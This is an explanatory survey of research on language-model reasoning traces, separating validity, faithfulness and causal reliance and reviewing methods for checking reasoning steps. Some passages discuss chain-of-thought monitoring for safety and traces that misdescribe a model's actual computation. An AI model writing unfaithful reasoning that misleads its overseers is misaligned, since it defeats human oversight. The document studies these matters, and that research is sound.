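# Whether a language model's reasoning is valid, faithful, or actually used: three separate properties of a written reasoning trace

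## What can be asked of a model's written reasoning?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Most current models write out some working before they answer a hard question. This working is the reasoning trace, which most papers call the chain of thought. It may be six lines long or several hundred paragraphs. Researchers divide it into steps to study it, but they use different rules. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) treats every sentence as a step, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) divides the trace at blank lines.

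Writing out the working tends to improve a model's answers, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. The transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass can carry out a fixed series of operations, but has difficulty continuing for as long as a particular problem needs, choosing each step based on the last result and stopping when finished. Text gets around this limit because the model can write down a partial result, take it back in as input and continue from there. The paper cites a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps.

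Developers also train for it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward when its final answer passes an automatic check. This makes the kind of text that came before right answers more likely. Neither the theorem nor the training requires the model to use the words the way a reader does.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity for AI safety in systems that "think" in human language, because overseers can read their reasoning traces for an intent to misbehave. How much overseers can learn from a trace depends on what they are trying to find out.

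### Three questions about a triangle

Take a school problem: what is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a typical model response, which in condensed form goes like this:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The question gives two of them, 5 and 12, so the hypotenuse is missing.
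3. By Pythagoras, a² + b² = c².
4. So c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
5. So c = 13.
6. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

The final answer is 30 cm.

We can ask whether each step follows. Here every step does, and a reader can check this by hand. A step is *valid* if it follows from the question and the earlier steps under the rules of the domain (here geometry and arithmetic), and a trace is valid if every step is. Nwadike and colleagues add that the steps should be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The next section gives an exact definition.

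It is much harder to tell whether the model got 30 this way. The 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, so a model may have memorised the 13, or even the 30, and written the squares and the root because solutions usually include them. A trace is *faithful* if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues ask for a simplified causal account that identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to include every multiplication inside the network. Even careful rereading of the six steps won't show whether they meet this standard.

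*Causal reliance* is whether changing the trace would change the answer. Suppose we replace the 13 in step 5 with 14 and let the model continue. If it now answers 31, the answer depended on that step; if it still answers 30, the number came from somewhere else. Reliance comes in degrees. Du and colleagues measure it by rerunning a model many times from just before a step and from just after it, and comparing how often each set of runs ends in the original answer. In one attempt at a competition geometry problem, they found two steps that begin "Alternatively, maybe" and in which the model looks for a mistake. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The other, in which the model found a sign error in the position of a single point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

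Logical support between steps also doesn't show whether the model used one step to write another. Step 6 of the triangle trace depends logically on step 5, but determining whether the model used step 5 when it wrote step 6 requires evidence about the model. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes "semantically inferred" dependence (which earlier steps suffice to justify a later one) from "behaviorally revealed" dependence (which earlier steps the model conditions on).

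Reliance and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but a model can rely on a step that is unfaithful. Suppose the model recalled 13 from memory, wrote out squares and a root as if it had calculated the number, and then actually added 5, 12 and 13. Changing the 13 would change the answer, so the model relied on step 5, yet steps 4 and 5 misdescribe where the 13 came from. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that a trace whose steps measurably affect the answer may still be unfaithful because it leaves out other important pathways.

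Conversely, a model could conceivably work through the whole procedure internally before writing a word, and then write down exactly that procedure. The description would be accurate, but editing it would not change the answer. Barez and colleagues would not call this trace faithful, because they also require the answer to depend causally on the written reasoning. Their usage is defensible, but it hides a distinction an overseer needs, since evidence that a model used a text does not by itself show that the text describes the model correctly.

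They also list soundness, by which they mean conformity to the norms of correct reasoning, as a condition. They then allow that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all their conditions jointly necessary. Soundness should not be required. If a model gets its arithmetic wrong and reports the wrong arithmetic accurately, the report is faithful, but a soundness condition would rule it out because the arithmetic is incorrect.

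### What each property belongs to

Suppose two models write the same six steps, but one squared and added as written while the other recalled the answer. Validity is the same for both because it depends only on the question and the text, so a checker can judge the steps without knowing who wrote them. Faithfulness does differ, and reliance may, because both also depend on the model.

The notation in the literature reflects this. In the definition that Levy and colleagues use, a later step sₜ causally depends on an earlier step s꜀ exactly when

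M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀),

where q is the question, M is the model, and ≉ means that the two outputs differ in meaning. Take away M and nothing remains to compute. Compare Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a benchmark for checking reasoning about supplied documents. Their checker is a function f(R, q, S) of the reference documents R, the question q and the trace S. The model that wrote S appears nowhere in it.

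The wording of the prompt can also affect how much a model's answer relies on its written steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 short texts. When told to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but a measure of how much the answer needed them barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt, which asked for the sentiment indicators one by one, raised the same kind of score from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The paper uses the first result to argue that faithfulness is "a model property, not a prompt property", but it seems safer to say that the property belongs to a model answering a particular prompt with a particular text. These scores also measure reliance, although the paper calls it faithfulness.

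### Right answers and convincing text

All three properties are separate from whether the answer is correct. A model can guess the correct answer, recall it, or reach it through two errors that cancel. Pham and colleagues had people label every step in 437 traces, chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. Of the traces with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for ordinary traces, but it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence about the steps before it.

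Plausibility is a relation between a text and its reader, and it is distinct from validity, faithfulness and use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that draws on a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, notes that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that shaped the output. A persuasive trace can also contain an invalid step that nobody notices.

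Levy and colleagues tested how well readers can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace a later sentence relies on. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for primary-school maths problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and recorded which deletions changed the meaning of a given later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence out of four, fifty times each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

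One item shows why readers often choose the wrong sentence. The problem is about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that sentence was removed. A sensible reader would pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres. The test measures only what the model writes next, so it doesn't show whether any of these deletions would have changed the final answer. Still, if readers do little better than chance on problems this easy, their sense of how an argument fits together is a poor way to find out what the model used.

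An overseer may care less about these properties than about whether reading the trace helps to catch bad behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate property in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one of their case studies, a monitor could detect when a planted hint had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

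### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Papers on "faithful reasoning" address two different subjects, which Pham and colleagues call *context faithfulness* and *process faithfulness*. A step has context faithfulness if every claim in it is supported by the source documents or follows from them. It has process faithfulness if it matches the model's own computation. A step can have either property without the other. For example, if a model misreads a document and the step accurately reflects that misreading, the step has process faithfulness but not context faithfulness.

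Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use "faithfulness" in a sense close to the context sense, with earlier steps in place of documents. Their "intra-chain faithfulness" concerns the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of what the steps state. In their opening example, a model must evaluate 1 raised to an enormous power, and it brings up the rule that any number to the power 0 is 1. They count this as a failure of faithfulness because the rule does not connect with the step before it. Their judgment does not depend on what happened inside the model when it wrote that line. In the terms used above, this is a complaint about validity or relevance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), on AI systems that search for information, likewise calls reasoning faithful when it is a valid summary of, or deduction from, the search results.

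Barez and colleagues use "faithful" in the process sense throughout. For them, the triangle trace would be unfaithful if the model had recalled the answer, even though the geometry is flawless.

Some definitions of faithfulness combine whether a model relies on its written reasoning with whether that reasoning is correct. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. The first requires only that the written chain be consistent, and the paper acknowledges that this cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. The second requires the model to compute its solution from the written intermediate step, rather than skip that step and work directly from the question. But it also requires the intermediate step to be correct, so a model that builds on its own mistake fails the test. *A Comprehensive Survey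 on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse the senses of the word, and its own catalogue includes a study that calls an instance faithful when the process and the answer are both correct.

From here on, "faithfulness" means agreement with the model's computation. *Groundedness* means agreement with the question or the supplied documents, and validity means following from earlier steps.

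### What rests on the confusion

The choice of words matters because some researchers use traces for more than getting better answers. Barez and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract, dating from the end of April 2024 to early June 2025. GPT-4o then read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the trace for safety or deployment. It placed 217 papers, or 21.7%, in the two highest levels, where a method or a safety argument depends on the trace being an account of the model's computation. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots.

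The figure is probably too high. In one check, a person classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers, but GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the person did not, and the person found no interpretability claim in nine of those ten. GPT-4o would be expected to put about 22 of 100 random papers in those levels. If ten of these don't belong there, and GPT-4o placed few others too low, the true share may be closer to 12%.

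Most of the disagreements involved papers that used traces inside a method, for instance as a reward signal. The instructions to GPT-4o help explain this, because they list "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of treating the trace as an account of the model's process. But methods often reward or verify steps without treating the trace that way. For example, a program that checks whether 25 + 144 = 169 is checking validity, and its result is correct even if the model never did the sum.

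## When is a reasoning step valid?

Textbook logic has a standard account of when an argument is valid, and Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, adapted it to reasoning traces. Their definition has four parts:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩. The selection s is a set of statements, and the inference i is one statement.
- A *reasoning trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩. The context C is a set of statements supplied with the question, and T is a sequence of steps.
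- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

The "faithful" of their title describes a system whose computations mirror this definition. The definition itself doesn't mention the model.

In a four-step deduction about a cat called Fae, the context contains "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores", "Carnivores are mammals" and "Vertebrates are animals".

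1. Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores. So Fae is a carnivore.
2. Fae is a carnivore, and carnivores are mammals. So Fae is a mammal.
3. Fae is a mammal, and mammals are vertebrates. So Fae is a vertebrate.
4. Fae is a vertebrate, and vertebrates are animals. So Fae is an animal.

All four inferences follow from their selections. But "mammals are vertebrates" is neither in the context nor the result of an earlier step, so the trace is not connected and therefore not valid, even though the statement is true. Step 4 is fine because it takes "Fae is a vertebrate" from step 3. The trace would also be invalid if step 3 selected only "Fae is a mammal" and "Vertebrates are animals". It would then be connected, but "Fae is a vertebrate" would not follow.

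Models seldom state which earlier steps they used for a new step, so a checker usually has to reconstruct them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so that if any one is removed, the rest are not enough. A step may have more than one such set. For example, if a trace works out the same number by two routes, either route will support the next step.

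### Validity without truth

"Cats are reptiles. Fae is a cat. So Fae is a reptile." This inference is valid, since the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. It is not *sound*, because soundness also requires true premises.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, used this difference to separate reasoning from recall. They generated problems like the one about Fae from true, false and fictional sets of facts. The models they tested, InstructGPT and GPT-3, were good at writing valid individual steps even when the facts were invented or false.

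Many machine-learning papers merge truth and validity. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, so the reptile step is an error. This rule is reasonable for someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion. But applying it to the reptile step requires knowledge of cats, whereas judging validity requires only the text and the rules of inference.

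### Four ways for a step to fail

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the criteria that researchers apply to reasoning steps and sorts them into four groups. The failing steps below are invented examples for the triangle problem, which asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm.

| Criterion | Requirement | A step that fails |
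|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The step agrees with the facts in the question or supplied documents | "The legs are 5 cm and 13 cm." |
| Validity | The step contains no error of inference or calculation | "c² = 169, so c = 14." |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have supplied what this step needs | "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13," when nothing has explained the 13 |
| Utility | The step helps to reach the correct answer | "The larger acute angle is about 67°." |

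A step can fail several of these criteria at once, and which ones a sentence fails can depend on its context. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

Only the coherence example is contested. The 13 follows from the question, so Lee and Hockenmaier would call the step valid but incoherent, while many of the papers they survey treat coherence as part of validity. Under Creswell and Shanahan's definition, the result depends on how a checker reconstructs the step's selection. The trace is not connected if the step selects "the hypotenuse is 13", but it passes if the step goes straight from the two legs to the perimeter.

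A reasoning step can be valid without being useful. When the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but does not help the proof. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

### Four standards for "follows"

The strictest common standard is entailment: the step must be true whenever the earlier statements are. *C2-Faith* gives language models that act as judges a demanding version of it. The prompt in *C2-Faith* (2026) requires a step to be a "direct logical consequence" of the previous steps, with all the necessary information in the context. (It calls this "causally follows", but the test is a logical one.)

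Entailment has an awkward feature, which is that contradictory premises entail everything. If a model misreads a puzzle and writes down clues that conflict, any later step follows from them. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, rule this out. Let Γ be the premises of a logic puzzle together with its structural rules. In their definition a step z is valid if

Γ ∪ {¬z} is unsatisfiable and Γ ∪ {z} is satisfiable.

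The first condition means that z cannot be false if Γ is true. The second means that Γ and z can be true together, so it fails if Γ contradicts itself.

Under this definition, a step's validity depends only on the puzzle, not on the steps before it. If a puzzle has only one solution, its clues entail every correct entry from the start, so a lucky guess is valid. Ali and colleagues also want steps to be *novel*, meaning roughly that the earlier steps don't already imply them, but a lucky guess is novel too. Their definition is therefore good for catching false deductions but will miss unsupported ones.

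A weaker standard is *non-contradiction*, under which a step passes if it doesn't conflict with what came before. "Fae is black" would pass, although nothing supports it. In mathematics the standard is often *correct calculation*. This is too narrow on its own, because a model can correctly add the legs of a right triangle, 5 and 12, and then give 17 as the hypotenuse. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the first error, also counts invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications as errors.

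Nwadike and colleagues combine local correctness under the rules of the domain with global consistency, both among the steps and with the conclusion. If the premises are consistent and entail every step, the steps can't contradict one another, so checking them against each other is redundant. That check is useful when the local check is weaker, since a trace might use x = 2 in one place and x = 3 in another, with correct arithmetic in both. The global check also catches a trace whose steps lead to 30 but whose final answer is 32. Consistency with the conclusion is still a weak requirement, because steps unrelated to an answer are consistent with it.

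### Steps that leave something out

A reasoning step can be valid even if it skips obvious intermediate steps, as both people and models do. Saparov and He call a step *atomic* if it takes exactly one application of a deduction rule. Going directly from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but not atomic, because it takes two applications and skips "Fae is a carnivore". When they scored whole proofs, the scores that allowed such skips tracked final-answer accuracy better than the score that required every intermediate step.

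But there has to be a limit on how much work a valid step can skip. Otherwise, "The perimeter is 30 cm" would be a valid one-step trace, because the answer to a well-posed maths problem follows from the question. Graders of difficult mathematics set the limit low. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded model solutions to olympiad-level problems and gave no credit to a step that relied on another result unless the solution had justified that result and applied it properly.

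A missing fact is a different problem from a missing inference. The broken trace about Fae needs the fact "mammals are vertebrates", which can't be deduced from the context. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a checker that tries to fill such gaps. The checker counts a trace as valid if it can infer, from the context, a consistent set of premises that entails every step. The restriction to the context matters because a checker free to add any premise could repair any gap between A and B by adding "if A, then B".

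There is no agreed standard for how obvious a fact must be before a model may omit it. Lee and Hockenmaier report that one group of annotators marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in a science explanation, while another group working with the same source marked it as unnecessary.

### Where one step ends

The definitions above assume that the trace is already divided into steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of earlier work starts a new step at every blank line. Little direct evidence supports this choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends it as the accepted default and points to a large human-labelled dataset in which paragraph breaks often seem to match changes of subgoal.

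Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond the First Error* that splitting at blank lines separates connected thoughts and produces too many steps in long traces. They removed the line breaks from existing traces, had a language model divide the text again by meaning, and used about 2,000 of the results to train another model to mark its own steps. *Reasoning Jury* objects to having a language model divide traces because the model may divide the same trace differently each time and may change the wording.

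How a trace is divided into steps affects its validity score. If one sentence in a six-sentence trace is invalid, five of six steps are valid (83%) when each sentence counts as a step, but only one of two (50%) when each three-sentence paragraph does. Small steps can also include sentences such as "Hmm, let me check that", which assert nothing and so can't follow from anything. *VeryTrace* (2026) handles differences between steps by translating the trace into typed steps, each of which is a computation, a premise taken from the context, a deduction or a conclusion. A program then verifies each step according to its type.

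### After the first error

Suppose step 5 of the triangle trace wrongly gives c = 14, and step 6 correctly adds 5 + 12 + 14 = 31. Under Creswell and Shanahan's definition, step 6 is valid because 31 follows from its selection, but the trace is invalid because of step 5.

People who label data for training or testing often decide otherwise. Pandit and colleagues count every step derived from a mistake as incorrect, because competition graders give full marks only to a solution that is correct throughout. Their experts labelled 780 of 1,860 steps incorrect. One early mistake can make many later steps count as incorrect, so 780 is not a count of separate mistakes.

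*ProcessBench* asks only for the earliest error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps is debatable. Jia and colleagues label the whole text up to a given step instead of the step alone. Once that text contains an error, every longer version also contains it.

Mukherjee and colleagues separate *native errors*, which arise within a step, from *accumulation errors*, where a step is logically valid but at least one of its premises is wrong. Step 5 is a native error, and step 6 is an accumulation error (valid but unsound, in the terms used earlier). This seems the most useful of these schemes for finding out what went wrong, because it records both that step 6's addition was right and that its result can't be trusted.

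### Ideas that the model takes back

Long traces often contain corrected mistakes, such as "So c = 14. Wait, 14² is 196, not 169. So c = 13." If a trace is valid only when every step is valid, this one is invalid even though the model corrected its error.

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge such passages, either step by step or as whole solutions. Under the labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a flawed step stays wrong even if later reasoning fixes it. Yang and colleagues add a rule that later steps are incorrect if they build on the mistake and correct if they fix it or start a new approach without errors. The instructions in *OPV* (2025) apply to whole solutions and accept one if its conclusions are right and at least one of its approaches is logically sound.

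*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labels the state of the argument after each step. The state is good if the reasoning the model currently maintains contains no unresolved error, and bad otherwise. A step can change the state in either direction. In the passage above, it turns bad at "c = 14" and good again at "c = 13". For traces with backtracking, Jia and colleagues similarly suggest deleting whatever the model has retracted and judging the derivation that remains.

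The choice of rule can reverse the meaning of a test result. Yang and colleagues gave three step-scoring models two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The solutions in one set had no errors, and those in the other had errors that were later corrected. One scorer, MathShepherd-PRM-7B, accepted 79% of the first set and only 27% of the second. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness. But if a single invalid step makes a trace invalid, the scorer was right to reject most of the second set and should have rejected the rest.

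For long traces, it makes more sense to ask whether the argument supporting the answer is valid, and to report errors elsewhere separately. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that about 89% of the erroneous steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME, a mathematics competition, did not serve as premises for the final answer. A language model judged which steps served as premises by reading the text, so the figure describes the structure of the written argument, not causal reliance. Saparov and He had already applied a similar rule to short proofs, counting a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if steps off that path are invalid.

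A temporary assumption needs different treatment from a retracted claim. An example is "Suppose c were 12. Then c² would be 144, but it is 169. So c is not 12." The first sentence doesn't follow from anything, but it isn't an error. Standard systems of logic let a prover make an assumption and later discharge it. Creswell and Shanahan's definition doesn't allow this, because every statement in a selection must come from the context or an earlier inference. A checker that applied the definition literally would reject every proof by contradiction written in this form.

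### When nothing is strictly entailed

Much everyday reasoning goes beyond what its premises guarantee. In one of Creswell and Shanahan's own examples, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The premises given in the context are that congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases, and that a runway is a kind of pathway. The conclusion in the trace is that more runways usually mean less congestion. This is plausible but not entailed. The same form of argument would lead to the false conclusion that penguins usually fly, since birds usually fly and penguins are birds.

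The instructions in *OPV* forbid guessing and incomplete induction. That rule suits mathematics, where a pattern can hold in many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41². Doctors and mechanics, however, need to generalise from cases to do most of their work.

One response is to check only whether the trace contradicts itself. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests abductive reasoning (inference to the explanation that best fits the evidence), has a judge model count claims that turn out to be wrong later in the trace. It separately counts contradictions that the model never acknowledges and errors that it notices and corrects. These counts indicate how carefully a model keeps track of its own claims. They don't measure how well the evidence supported a claim when the model made it, so a wild guess that the model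 never revisits will pass.

The other response is to add the missing generalisation as a premise, as a checker like *VeriCoT* is designed to do. With the premise "what usually holds for pathways usually holds for runways", the airport inference becomes valid. Someone who doubts the conclusion now has to dispute the new premise, and checking validity cannot settle whether that premise is true.

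## How can the validity of steps be checked?

A program can redo a sum, but it can't directly tell whether one English sentence follows from another. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever the domain allows them, such as verifying arithmetic or running a proof checker, and they treat judging against a rubric as weaker evidence. Most reasoning traces mix symbols with ordinary prose, so a checker has to either leave the judgment to a trained model or translate the prose into something a program can check. (Process reward models, which learn to score steps from labelled examples, are the subject of the next section.)

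### Parsing sentences back into logic

Steps are much easier to check when the researchers control the language. Saparov and He generated their dataset, PrOntoQA, from logic. A program creates a small hierarchy of concepts, such as cat, carnivore and mammal, and produces a proof by moving up it. A simple grammar then turns each formula into a sentence, so "for all x, if x is a cat then x is a carnivore" becomes "Every cat is a carnivore." In the fictional version, invented words such as "wumpus" replace the real terms.

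This grammar also works in reverse. The checker takes the sentences that a model has written, parses each one into a formula and searches for a derivation from the earlier formulas. It then labels each step:

- A step is *strictly valid* if it needs only the kind of deduction found in the original proofs, which takes "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore".
- It is *broadly valid* if it needs a further rule, for example to get from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" to "cats are mammals".
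- Otherwise it is *invalid*.

On fictional problems that take five deductions, about 93% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid.

These labels don't rely on any model's judgment, but they do require the model being tested to keep to the grammar. If a sentence doesn't parse, Saparov and He mark it incorrect, so "Fae, being a cat, must eat meat" would count as an error even if the inference were valid. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that rule-based checks in general may not extend to commonsense reasoning or to mathematics beyond simple word problems, because solutions there can't be straightforwardly represented as graphs.

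### Scoring entailment with a classifier

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text supports another. A classifier trained for it takes a premise and a hypothesis, in any wording, and returns probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a suite of scores for reasoning traces, use the contradiction probability. Their self-consistency score for a trace with steps h₁, h₂, … is

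1 − max p(hᵢ contradicts hⱼ), taken over all pairs with j < i.

Suppose a trace about the 5-12 triangle reads "c² = 169. So c = 14. The perimeter is 31." If the classifier gives the first two sentences a contradiction probability of 0.80, and the other two pairs 0.05 and 0.10 (invented numbers), the score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Only the highest probability counts because, as Golovneva and colleagues argue, a contradiction anywhere in the chain signals that the whole argument has failed. A companion score compares each step with each sentence of the question in the same way.

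Checking pairs of sentences for contradictions is a weak test of validity because it can miss contradictions that involve three or more sentences. For example, "Every cat is indoors", "Fae is a cat" and "Fae is in the garden" can't all be true, but any two of them can. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, compare each step only with the next one, so their check would also miss a contradiction between steps 2 and 5.

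The scores are also hard to turn into a pass-or-fail judgment. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cut-off that separates good traces from deliberately damaged ones in one dataset may not work in another. For one of their scores, a cut-off chosen on a set of science deductions would have flagged as bad almost every trace in a set of commonsense explanations, including the undamaged ones.

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) also tests for entailment. It splits each step into separate claims, treats one as the conclusion and the rest as premises, and computes the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A conclusion that is merely compatible with its premises gets a low score. The method also scores each conclusion for contradiction with the question and all earlier conclusions. On each measure, the trace receives the score of its worst step. One of the paper's examples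 of a bad step is "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth," which doesn't establish that the Moon orbits the Earth.

Since people often leave out premises like that one, Prasad and colleagues offer a looser alternative, which measures how much easier the conclusion is to predict once a model has read the premises:

log g(conclusion | premises) − log g′(conclusion)

g and g′ are the probabilities that two language models assign to the conclusion, the first trained to produce it with the premises and the second without them. If the premises raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the score is log 50, or about 3.9. But premises can make a conclusion more predictable without entailing it, as in the earlier example about birds and penguins.

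### Asking a language model to judge

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. It takes the question, the earlier steps and the step to be checked, usually with instructions and a few worked examples, and outputs a label.

To test such judges, *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, whose main set contains 3,360 labelled steps from 1,002 model-written answers. Annotators first decided whether a step stated a fact, drew an inference, or did both. They checked facts against passages from Wikipedia. To judge validity separately from truth, they checked inferences against the question and the earlier steps, assuming that all the stated facts were true. One example answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas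 figure is wrong, but the annotators' instructions count the inference as correct.

Jacovi and colleagues compared four prompted language models with a smaller entailment classifier, using a score out of 100 that weights each class of label equally. The classifier had the highest score of the five, 88.4, at deciding whether a Wikipedia passage supported a stated fact. It had the lowest, 47.3, at deciding whether a step followed from earlier steps, while the best language model scored 77.6. They say this is probably because training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logical structures. The low score is a serious problem for metrics like ROSCOE and ReCEval, which rely on such classifiers.

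The prompted judges were instead biased towards calling steps correct. Jacovi and colleagues got better results by asking them about each step and combining the verdicts than by asking once about the whole answer. GPT-3's score for whole answers rose from 35.6 to 71.9 this way, and PaLM 2's from 61.9 to 76.4. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the difference between the two methods matters more than the scores.

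People also find these judgments hard. Agreement among REVEAL's annotators on logical steps was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because at least one step in each had no clear majority label. A judge's label also comes without a proof, so anyone who doubts it has to check the step again.

### Checking a step against its premises alone

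A judge that reads a whole trace may accept a bad step because an earlier bad step supports it. To avoid this, Mukherjee and colleagues first have a language model list the current step's premises, which are the earlier steps it depends on. The judge then checks the step's calculation on its own and its logic against only those premises. A program then follows the links between steps to find accumulation errors, which are valid steps that rest on wrong premises.

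On incorrect solutions to primary-school maths problems, GPT-4o recognised only 13% of the accumulation errors when it saw all the preceding text, but 45% when it worked from premises it had picked out itself. If the first stage misses a premise, however, a good step can look unsupported. This problem greatly reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. On solutions with correct answers, its accuracy in labelling steps fell from 92% to 65% when it worked from its own list of premises, whereas GPT-4o's stayed above 98%.

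The method of Mukherjee and colleagues treats each premise as either right or wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, allow for doubt. They start from an entailment model E, which takes a set of claims and a new claim and returns a number between 0 and 1. Their checker goes through the trace in order, computes E for each step from the claims it has kept so far, and then keeps the step as a premise with that probability. It repeats the whole run many times and averages. The score it estimates for step k is

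τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E(C(α), Cₖ),

where the sum runs over every possible selection α of the earlier claims, C(α) is the set of claims in that selection, and Cₖ is the step.

In the triangle trace, step 5 contains the mistake "c = 14" and step 6 is "the perimeter is 31". Suppose E assigns 0.1 to step 5, and assigns 0.9 to step 6 if step 5 is among the premises and 0 if it isn't. Step 6 then scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09. A checker that always kept step 5 as a premise would have given step 6 a score of 0.9. Step 6 is valid but scores low because of step 5, so the score measures soundness.

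The "guarantees" in the title apply to the averaging. For a trace with m steps, ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to bring every estimated score within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For six steps, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 275 runs. But the exact value is itself an average of E's outputs, so extra runs make the estimate more precise without correcting E's mistakes about an inference.

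### Translating steps for a solver

Formal methods check the logic with a program that applies fixed rules. *VeriCoT* uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether a step follows from the premises, *VeriCoT* gives Z3 the premises and the negation of the step. If they can't all be true together, the step follows.

A language model translates each step into a formula, adding new terms when the existing ones are not enough. If the formula neither follows from what came before nor contradicts it, the model proposes extra premises from the question, the documents or common sense, and the solver checks the step again. The output is either a pass, with a list of the premises used, or a reason for failure: the step contradicts something, has too little support ("ungrounded"), or cannot be translated.

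The paper's own example concerns a boy called Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. The trace says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. A solver has no idea how ages work, so the language model supplies a premise:

for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

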